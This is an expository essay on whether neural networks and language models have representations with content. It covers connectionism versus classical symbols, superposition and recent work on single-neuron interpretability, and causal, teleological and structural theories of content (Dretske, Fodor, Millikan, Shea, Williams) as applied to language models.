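Connectionists have answered classicists in three ways. The most radical answer is that networks replace symbols. On this view, "add -ed" summarizes how English speakers form the past tense, but no rule or symbol in their heads corresponds to it. A more conciliatory answer is that the brain does manipulate symbols, and networks explain how neurons do it. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to grant this. The third answer, Smolensky's, is that symbolic rules approximate what a network does, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. The rules work well in many cases, but only the network-level description is exact.

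These answers lead to different expectations about errors. A network that implements a rule should apply it equally well to rare and common words, apart from lapses of memory or attention. If the rule only approximates what the network does, the network should make more errors where examples were rare or where a similar case interferes.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, expect current networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and eliminating them. Their main proposal assigns symbols and networks to different levels of Marr's scheme. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem a mind has to solve, while networks describe the algorithm by which minds and machines approximate a solution.

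The evidence that people think in symbols was largely behavioural. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences they have never heard, and learn rules from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this behaviour no longer favours a symbolic algorithm, because neural networks now do the same things. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have been common in their training text. In an analysis that Griffiths and colleagues cite, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure not found in any sentence in its training data.

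Learning from few examples was the hardest of the three for networks, and much of the improvement came from a method called meta-learning. Ordinary training fits a network to one task, while meta-learning gives it practice at generalising through a long series of small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and new cases to judge. If the categories in those tasks always depend on shape, the network learns to use shape for new categories too, just as it would learn to use colour if they depended on colour. Networks trained this way have learned formal languages from small samples, and in some experiments they matched people's answers, including their mistakes, better than purely symbolic models did.

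Classicists claim that only symbol systems are systematic by default. Griffiths and colleagues report that training a standard network on perfectly systematic data does not make it generalise systematically, even with newer architectures. The right kind of practice helps it do so much more. Systematicity in networks therefore seems to depend on how they learn, rather than following automatically from their design.

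Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Language models train on trillions of words, while a person learns a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million. A misspelling or a change of capitalisation can still change a model's behaviour in ways that look piecemeal. The networks also show these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, including language, computer code and mathematics. Griffiths and colleagues think this last fact supports the division of labour, because the symbols are in the task that the network learns to approximate.

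The argument succeeds against anyone who infers inner symbols from behaviour alone. It gives much weaker support to the claim that networks work without such symbols, since a network might produce the behaviour using symbols it learned to build in training. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, and some researchers have found symbol-like circuits in language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity was about representations, but most tests of networks measure only behaviour, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. One popular test asks a network to translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions, and critics have argued that a network can score well on it with simple tricks that need no structured representations.

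### Neurons, directions and distances

Researchers looking for representations inside a language model need to know which of its physical or computational states could be the vehicles. The obvious candidate is the single neuron, one number computed in a feed-forward block. Another is a direction in activation space, which is a fixed mixture of many numbers. The lover role (1, 1), for example, was a direction in a two-dimensional space. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present in some activations with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results.

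Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore writes along its own direction, though many other directions do not correspond to any single neuron.

Mallory expects several kinds of representational vehicle in one network and assigns some content to directions and some to relations between activations, because an attention head compares queries with keys by taking their dot products. The numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary, by contrast, work like arbitrary names, so two tokens with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common.

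Mallory adds a condition to the connectionist idea of similarity as closeness. Relations between vehicles represent relations between things only if some operation in the system uses the relations between vehicles. Attention heads meet this condition because they compare vectors. Older recurrent networks compress the preceding text into a single vector and have no operation that compares the vectors for separate words. A researcher might find that two words' vectors lie close together in such a network, but on his account that closeness would represent nothing for the network itself.

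### More features than neurons

In the early 2020s many researchers stopped trying to interpret networks one neuron at a time, because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others.

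Two neurons can represent five concepts in this way. Give the concepts five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one concept is active alone, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right concept. The threshold fails when two concepts on either side of a third are active together. Each of them then reads only 0.19, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network in which "dog" and "heart", when active together, are misread as "apple".

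The arrangement is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. It also works far better in a space of thousands of dimensions than in one of two, because the larger space has room for a very large number of directions that hardly interfere with one another.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions, among other possibilities, features whose directions are exactly at right angles but do not line up with the neurons. The two roles in the tensor example fit this description. Each role uses both numbers, but there are only as many roles as numbers, and recovery is exact.

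Researchers who accepted superposition trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of features. The results were impressive at first but later less so. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams got different lists from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

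### The return to single neurons in 2026

Several groups have since returned to analyzing models in terms of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

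In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples. He had helped propose that explanation, but now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share. In a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

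Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This is generalisation, as when the unit for hay-eating extended its response from horses to donkeys. In superposition, a neuron would instead respond to unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time.

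The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The change over time is also hard to measure. In 2023 Cammarata's project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing that figure directly with 90%. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, though the tools and the standard have changed since 2023.

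Predictions are a better test than labels, because a vague description should predict badly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, though text on a related subject would have been a harder comparison. The agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Some neurons still had several unrelated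 meanings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers seem unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect in both cases, which makes it doubtful that it represents any particular John rather than the name.

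Facts were more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which is the gradual failure connectionists had predicted. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a distributed representation of a fact can have readable parts.

These findings complicate Chalmers's description of networks, in which the units of computation lie below the units of meaning. If most neurons have one main meaning, the two levels are closer together than he supposed. But unlike a classical symbol, which is either present or absent, a neuron is active to some degree, and that degree affects what the network computes next. A list of every neuron's meaning also wouldn't reveal what the neurons mean in combination, which is one of Nanda's worries. A neuron for "John" could be equally active for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the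 model would still need some way to bind John to the right role.

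## Theories on which content comes from causes and functions

Researchers usually label a neuron by what activates it. If it becomes active whenever a text mentions John, they call it a neuron for "John". The simplest theory of content turns this practice into a definition, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The theory is attractive because causes are physical and don't depend on an interpreter, so it might explain how a thought can be about something without anyone having agreed on what it means.

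### Why the frog could never be wrong

Flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, and the frog shoots out its tongue when the state occurs. Occasionally a bee causes the state instead. Millière and Buckner use this case against the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it. On that theory, the frog's state represents flies or bees, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. If a speck of dirt also causes the state, then the state represents flies, bees or dirt. This is the disjunction problem, which the badly lit horse also raised and which Fodor put in its best-known form in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, each candidate error stops counting as an error on this theory as soon as it happens.

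The problem also arises without mistakes. A story about someone's childhood dog may remind a listener of his own childhood cat, causing a thought about a cat even though he hasn't mistaken anything for one. The simple theory also doesn't determine which link in a causal chain a state represents. Light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern sets off the neural state, so the fly, the light and the pattern are all reliable causes.

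Language models make the causal chain longer. The nearest cause of any state in a model is a string of tokens, and the city of Paris is a more distant cause that acts through the people who wrote about it. Mere correlations are also easy to find in a large network. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the size of the model.

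One early repair counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This may exclude a bee at dusk, but it doesn't exclude the pattern on the retina, which causes the state in good light too. It also leaves unexplained why good conditions, rather than bad ones, should determine what the state means. Many later theories base the explanation on what the state is for.

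### Dretske's indicator functions

Fred Dretske started from a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C when, given the background circumstances,

P(C | R) = 1

Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates a condition only if it never occurs without that condition. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. It would no longer do so if people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them. Indication alone can't explain error, but functions can, because a state can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart may fail to pump. A state acquires the function of indicating something when evolution or learning recruits it to control behaviour because it indicates that thing. On this account, the state that controls a frog's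 tongue came to do so because it indicated flies, so when a bee sets it off, the frog misrepresents the bee.

Dretske used bacteria to illustrate a difficulty with his own theory. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A person holding a bar magnet can lead them upward to their deaths. The magnets then misrepresent the water above if their function is to indicate where oxygen is scarce, but they are accurate if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria reached the sediment by following the field. For a time Dretske held that a creature represents the distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no finite list of nearer causes could be what it represents instead. Barry Loewer pointed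 out that the list is finite after all, because learning ends at death.

When a state gets its function from learning, it can be unclear what that function is. Suppose a teacher trains a pupil to go into state X on seeing a dog, and the day after the training ends, a fox sets off X. Dretske's theory should count this as a mistake. But a fox would have set off X the day before as well, so perhaps the pupil learned "dog or fox". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected to using the teacher's intention to teach "dog" to settle the question, because that explains the meaning of the pupil's state by something that already has meaning.

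### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to do without functions and history. Bees set off the frog's state, he could say, only because flies do. If flies stopped setting it off, bees would stop too, but if bees stopped, flies would carry on. In general, a state X means *fly* if:

1. It is a law that flies cause X.
2. Anything else that causes X does so only because flies do, and flies do not cause X because the other things do.
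3. This dependence holds at each moment and does not consist in what happened first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food.

An electrode in the frog's brain could trigger the state regardless of how flies affected it, which violates the second condition. Researchers do much the same to a language model when they write a pattern directly into its activations. It is also unclear why the dependence should hold at all. The natural explanation, that the state means "fly" and the frog mistakes bees for flies, assumes the meaning the theory was supposed to explain.

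Applied to language models, Fodor's conditions tend to imply that a state means a word rather than the thing the word names. Suppose that only the word "Paris" sets off a certain state. If the word stopped setting off the state, the city would no longer affect it either. If the city changed its name, the word would still set off the state. The city's influence therefore depends on the word's, but not the reverse, so the state means the word. If "Paris", "Parigi" and "the capital of France" can each set off a state, none of these links depends on the others. No link is then the basic one, so the conditions give the state no content.

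### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan explained a state's content by what uses the state instead of what causes it. The essay *Teleosemantics* illustrates her distinction between the producer and the consumer of a signal with vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm, and look down at a snake alarm. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkey that hears the call is the consumer. The call is true when the consumer's response would help it survive. A call can therefore mean "leopard" even if most such calls are false alarms.

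Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. The frog's consumer is the machinery that catches and swallows prey. It fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where the tongue landed, whatever the pattern on the retina. This gives a principled reason to exclude the retinal pattern as the content of the frog's signal.

It is hard to say which description of the fly captures what the consumer needed. For example, if rabbits that freeze when a certain neuron responds to a dog survive more often than other rabbits, the neuron spreads. But these rabbits also freeze at anything that looks like a dog, and selection favoured that disposition just as much. Millikan and Karen Neander replied that dogs explain why the neuron spread, because dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes don't. Critics answered that, by this reasoning, the neuron should mean a certain kind of "predator", and the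 frog's state should mean "food" and not "fly".

The approach can give a rather modest result when applied to networks. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyses one algorithm that learns a vector for each word and concludes that these vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this reading, the vector for "Paris" describes which words tend to appear around "Paris". However, a transformer's later layers may use its running vector in ways that have no counterpart in this simpler algorithm.

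### Shea's task functions and Swampman

Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allowed more kinds of history to give a state its function. On his account, a system has a task function when it brings about an outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and some stabilising process helps to explain why it does. That process may be natural selection, learning, the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival, or, for an artefact, deliberate design. An inner state's content comes from a relation to the world, such as a correlation, that the system exploits in performing the task. Whether the state represents the world correctly then explains whether the system succeeds or fails. Shea proposes that, at least in many central cases, task functions pick out the outputs that count as successes. He does not think every output needs to be explained by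 correct or incorrect representation.

Content therefore depends on what the task is, and one history may fit several descriptions of the task. For example, frogs that caught flies also caught food. These descriptions are usually similar for an animal, but they may differ widely for a language model, because producing the likely next word and saying something true are different tasks, even when the same sentence does both.

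Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is also a problem for all theories that rely on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living man. The duplicate walks, talks and recognises the man's friends. But he has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so on Dretske's and Millikan's theories his inner states are about nothing. Many people find that hard to accept of someone who behaves exactly as the original would.

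Shea accepts part of this conclusion. When Swampman first appears, nothing determines which of his movements would count as successes, so his states have no settled content. They begin to acquire it once he starts to learn from the results of his actions. The lack of content is therefore temporary, but it is still awkward that the same explanation ("he reached for the cup because he saw it") is false at first and true some time later.

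In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply the case to language models. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The network would give the same answers as the trained model, but on their view its states would represent nothing until further training gave them functions. If they are right, a researcher cannot determine what a model's states represent from its weights and activations alone, but also needs to know how the model was trained and what the training rewarded.

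### Butlin's argument about next-token training

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used this kind of theory to argue that models trained only to continue text represent only text. On his account, a part gets its function from what the whole system is supposed to do. A medical chatbot is supposed to diagnose patients, so its states could have the function of tracking rashes, even if it receives only words. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was supposed to produce likely continuations of text. To do that it had to keep track of words, their order and what tends to follow them, so it could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself.

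GPT-3 could also answer many trivia questions, which seems to count against Butlin. He replied that common sentences tend to agree with the facts. A model that names Richard I as the king before John may represent that Richard came before John, or only that sentences saying so are common. Butlin preferred the second explanation, partly because he expected such a model to repeat common misconceptions. He also thought it didn't matter that people use the model to find things out, because a use gives a state its function only if it helped to shape the state, and these uses came after training.

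Suppose that most training texts on the subject say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that completes a sentence that way has predicted well. By the only standard its training applied, nothing in the model has gone wrong, so none of its states has misrepresented the Wall. Theories of content are supposed to allow for error, but next-token prediction seems to allow only for errors about text.

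Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, supports this with a thought experiment. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing would plausibly become good at predicting it, so success at prediction is not enough for reference to the world. A model of English could still have states that track what English texts describe, because the things described helped to shape those texts. Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his position.

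### Two routes from text to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting tokens is a task within language, but they treat it as the model's proximate function and argue that training can also give the model ultimate functions that concern the world. On their account, an inner state represents a thing only if the two are causally linked and training selected the state for carrying information about that thing.

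They think the link is easy to find. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because other people passed the information on. A language model gets its information through a similar chain. If such a chain is good enough for people, its length is no special objection to models. The remaining question is whether training gives a state the right function, and they describe two ways it might.

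One argument is that post-training can give a model's states the function of tracking the world. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. It keeps and strengthens states that carry information about the world because they help produce the preferred answers. Such a model would be wrong about the Great Wall by the standard used to train it. The model need not be accurate in general, since a state can fail to track what it has the function of tracking. But the argument applies only if accuracy is an explicit criterion in the comparisons, and only to the subjects on which the comparisons emphasised it.

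Grindrod finds it odd that post-training, a comparatively marginal procedure, should make the difference between having content and lacking it. Base models were impressive before anyone tuned them on ratings, and that raised the question of whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that simple animals have states with content and that complex systems can do impressive things without any. This answers the point about impressiveness, because these theories never tied content to how impressive a system is. Grindrod's point still gives some reason to doubt a different claim, that post-training gives content to everything a base model has learned. A light adjustment may leave many states unchanged, in which case it did little to select them.

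The other route relies on pre-training alone, and Coelho Mollo and Millière present it as more controversial. The same situation can usually be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation. Suppose each text says which of four rooms each of three people is in. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements. If the three sentences can come in any order and each has two possible wordings, every arrangement has 6 × 8 = 48 descriptions, which makes 3,072 texts in all. A model could memorise what follows each text, but it would do better to keep three variables with four values each, and training that rewards prediction across many texts favours that solution.

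The states that hold the variables would have the function of tracking who is where, and not just which words occurred. This requires the domain to have a stable structure that shows in the text, and tracking that structure must be an efficient way to predict the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is most plausible for domains with formal rules, such as board games. Their main evidence is a small network trained on transcripts of Othello games. When researchers altered the states that seemed to stand for the board, the network's predictions changed accordingly. Ordinary text has no such fixed rules, so extending the argument to it requires further evidence.

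They also suggest that a prompt can set a task about the world. For example, one might pair a few colour words with numerical colour values and leave the model to supply the values for other words. Whether the model succeeds depends on the colours themselves. This is the weakest part of their case, because the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and nothing during a single pass keeps some states and discards others according to how well they did. Prompting is therefore probably not selection in the sense that Millikan or Shea had in mind.

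They accept a strange consequence of relying on history, which is that two models with identical weights can differ in content. Suppose one model went through both stages of training and the other, by an enormous coincidence, reached the same weights after only the first. The states that owe their content to post-training in the first model would lack that content in the second, though no probe or intervention could tell the models apart.

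Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for content about the world. CLIP, for example, receives pictures as well as words because it learned to match images with their captions. They doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching requires.

### Truth, or what raters accept

The judges in the post-training example rank answers on truth alone. Actual training depends on truth less directly, because the weights change in response to a reward model's score, which only predicts what people would prefer. As with Dretske's bacteria, several conditions lie along one causal path, and there is selection for all of them. Where raters can tell true answers from false ones, they accept the true answer, and it also scores well. The training history then fits "track the truth" and "track what raters accept"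 equally well.

The two descriptions diverge when raters are wrong. If they too believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they will prefer the answer with that claim, and training will strengthen the states that produced it. The defence that Millikan and Neander gave for the rabbit works badly here. Real dogs drove the selection in that case, because dogs eat rabbits and things that merely look like dogs don't. Training on ratings selects states by their score, and a falsehood that convinces raters scores as well as a truth.

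Facts can still influence the ratings. If raters look up the height of the Eiffel Tower before choosing between two answers, the height helps determine which answer wins, and states that track it have an advantage. One could also appeal to design, since Shea allows an artefact to get its functions from its makers, and developers may intend the ratings to reward accuracy. The Great Wall answer would then be a mistake whatever the raters thought. But this makes the content of the model's states depend on the developers' intentions, which is what Fodor objected to in the case of the teacher. So ratings support content about the world much better on subjects where raters could have caught an error than on subjects where they couldn't.

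When a program checks a model's answers during training, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. If the task is to multiply 17 by 24, the program accepts only 408, however persuasive the case for another number. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code, and the reward depends on what the code does. An internal state that tracks the value of a variable at some line can help the model earn that reward. If it does, training selects the state for tracking that value, which no reader's approval could change. On Shea's account, this kind of training provides a clearer task function than ratings do.

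However, a program that passes every test may still be faulty, and training rewards passing the tests. Mathematics is also difficult for causal theories because numbers don't cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mathematical relations among the general objections to these theories. So checked mathematics provides a firm standard of success but not the causal link that Coelho Mollo and Millière require.

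Tool use can give a model both a causal link to things outside text that doesn't pass through a human author and a reward that depends on those things. Suppose that a model learns to manage files by issuing commands, and that its reward depends on whether a certain file ends up in the right folder. The file's location affects what the commands return and determines whether the model succeeds. A state that training selected for carrying information about that location would meet the conditions of Dretske, Millikan and Shea about as well as many animal states do, provided the reward is based on the folder itself and not on the model's report of it. This strengthens the case for content about things outside text, but only for the things on which the reward depended, so a model that represents a file's location may still have no comparable representation of Paris.

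### Why meaningful words do not settle the matter

The word "Paris" in a model's answer could refer to the city even if none of the model's inner states did. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to an original naming. Someone who knows almost nothing about Aristotle, or who believes false things about him, can still refer to him by using a name passed down by other speakers. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models, arguing that a model's words can refer to things in the world if the model counts as part of a linguistic community whose words already do.

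Kripke also required that speakers intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design serves the same purpose as this intention because it ensures that the model continues past usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and allows that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that literal meaning requires certain intentions, that models cannot plausibly have them, and that deferring to other speakers cannot replace them (*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, 2025).

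Grindrod reaches the opposite conclusion by using theories of language instead of theories of mind. Gareth Evans distinguished people who have dealings with a name's bearer, and so add information to the practice of using the name, from people who only draw on that information. Everyone alive today can only draw on it when talking about Aristotle, and Grindrod thinks language models are in that position when they talk about anything. He also draws on Millikan's account of language, on which a word survives because its use serves both speakers and hearers. A particular use of the word gets its meaning from that history and needs no accompanying mental state. A model's words are part of such a history because the model produces them as a result of how people have used them, unlike a sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand.

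If a model's words inherit their reference, they do so because of how people have used them. The words would still refer even if Butlin's original argument were correct and the model's internal states tracked only text. Grindrod holds both that the output is meaningful and that a model trained only on next tokens doesn't meet the conditions for mental content. So a true and meaningful answer about the Eiffel Tower is no evidence that anything inside the model stands for Paris. In the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea, an internal state's content depends on what it has the function of tracking, and the public meaning of a word doesn't provide that function.

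Inheritance also cannot explain how a model could refer to something with a new name. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who regard a model's output as meaningful because it derives from human text, point out that models seem able to introduce such names, for instance for the parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. No earlier speaker used the name for that part, so the model cannot have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model might intend to name something if attributing intentions to it best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind. On either account, what the new name refers to depends partly on the model itself.

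## Theories on which content comes from structure and inferential role

A street map represents buildings by arranging its dots as the buildings are arranged, even though no dot resembles the building it stands for. If the station's dot lies between the dots for the church and the bridge, the station lies between the church and the bridge. Some philosophers think that inner states can represent in the same way. Structural theories start from the relations among a system's states, whereas causal and teleological theories explain each state's content separately, by its causes or its function.

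### Correspondence and the rat's map

A structural correspondence is a mapping from inner states to outside things that preserves relations. Let f(a) be the thing that the mapping assigns to state a, R a relation among the states, and S a relation among the things. The correspondence is perfect if, for all states a and b,

R(a, b) ⇔ S(f(a), f(b))

Two states stand in R exactly when the things assigned to them stand in S. R and S can be different kinds of relation, and real correspondences are usually partial.

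The standard example is the "place cells" in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular familiar spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong excitatory connections and tend to fire together, so the strength of a connection reflects how close the two spots are. According to several models of navigation that Williams cites, the rat can also run this network "offline" to plan a route.

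Suppose a rat's map of a corridor has four cells, a, b, c and d, one for each of four spots in a row. Strong connections join a to b, b to c, and c to d. Activity that starts at d, the cell for the spot with food, spreads to c, then b, then a, and a rat at the first spot can follow the chain back to the food. If someone blocks the corridor between the second and third spots overnight, the connection between b and c is still strong in the morning. The map now misrepresents the corridor, so the rat sets off on a route that no longer exists.

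### Why a mapping is not enough

Correspondences of this kind are too easy to find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our experience. Newman argued that any collection of things has any structure you like, as long as it contains enough things.

If we assign coins worth 1, 2, 5 and 10 pence to cells a, b, c and d, and call two coins "neighbours" when their cells have a strong connection, the rat's cells correspond to the coins as well as they correspond to the corridor. The same pairs of coins are also next to each other in value, which is a natural relation, so objecting that the "neighbour" relation is made up doesn't help much.

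Most structural theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success at some task depends on it. The coins fail this condition because the rat would find its food just as well if someone melted them. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie state the condition in terms of how the system interprets the resemblance. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski treat it as a causal claim that a closer match between the map and the terrain should make the animal succeed more often. Shea explains it in terms of his task functions.

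Robert Cummins instead holds that a map's structure determines what it depicts and its use determines what it is applied to. For him, error is a mismatch between the two, as when someone tries to walk around Rome with an accurate map of Paris. This explains error neatly, but the claim that structure determines what a map depicts is still open to Newman's objection.

Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. Causal sensitivity requires that later processing respond to the inner relation itself. In an example he takes from Shea, differences in colour among neurons might mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Success relevance requires that the match with the outside structure explain why the system does well. Distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain might mirror distances among asteroids in a far galaxy, and the frog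 might be sensitive to the distances in its brain, but the match with the asteroids would not explain why it catches flies.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition for certain relations. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that when a model names the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a particular vector to the running vector, and this moves the prediction from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, it tended to move "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. As Williams observes, sensitivity to one relation between vectors doesn't establish sensitivity to others, such as the distance between them.

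### Colour words and colours

Colour is a good test case because psychologists have measured its structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) located 18 common English colour words in CIELAB, a space with coordinates for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. Distances in this space track how different two colours look to people. They then collected the activations for the same words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models of the time.

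For each space, they made a table of how similar every colour is to every other, then compared the rankings in the two tables. Their score, Kendall's tau, is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. The best layer of the best model scored 0.33, which means the rankings agreed on about two comparisons in three, where chance would give one in two. The other two models reached about 0.25. The two spaces agreed, for instance, in placing violet close to purple and lavender and far from black and gray.

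Williams points out two explanations of the match that don't require the model to represent colours. One is coincidence, which Newman's objection gives us reason to take seriously. It is not very plausible here, because the match appeared in three separately trained models and was no longer statistically significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours.

The other explanation is that the activations match the structure of text, which happens to match the structure of colour. The model might use only the first match. Abdou and colleagues provide some support for this. They also tested simple counts of which words occur near each colour word, without a neural network, and the best of these scored 0.17. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the perceptual space less well, as one would expect if patterns of word use shape the activations.

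A more general result supports the same conclusion. In many models the activations for the twelve months form a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a regularity in text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this regularity produces the circle in simpler models that learn word vectors, and their predictions also fit large language models. But the circle remains even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this by a hidden variable, presumably something like the time of year, that affects the statistics of many words at once. On this explanation, models get the circle directly from text, which has this structure because of the calendar.

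Newer models don't match perceived colour more closely. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested six models with colour descriptions in several languages. Five of the models were trained only on text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, alignment with CIELAB ranged from 0 to 0.2 and fell towards the output layers. Alignment between the same colours described in two languages ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages, rather than the geometry of colour perception.

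Words may still influence a model's representations when it processes images as well as text. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that in such models, the shades that people call "green" cluster tightly together. This may not be a defect, since human colour perception shows a similar effect.

### What would make colour the thing exploited

Williams's answer depends on the model's task. Like Shea, he identifies the task by the outcomes that training stabilised. A model trained only on prediction succeeds when it produces probable text, whether or not the text is true.

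Such a model could still exploit a correspondence with the world as an intermediate step. To continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the actual capitals and then depart from them, or it might go directly from one class of words to another. So we can't tell from the task alone which correspondence the model exploits. But Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, thinks that training on human ratings gives more reason to expect a correspondence with the world.

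Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that this later training matters much, because it mainly controls the model's output and changes its internal representations little. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because training can preserve a structure for a new reason without reshaping it. But the ratings have to cover the subject, and few raters judge a model's answers about whether teal looks more like navy than like olive. If they regularly checked whether the colour code a model gave for "dusty rose" looked right, the model's success would depend on how colours look.

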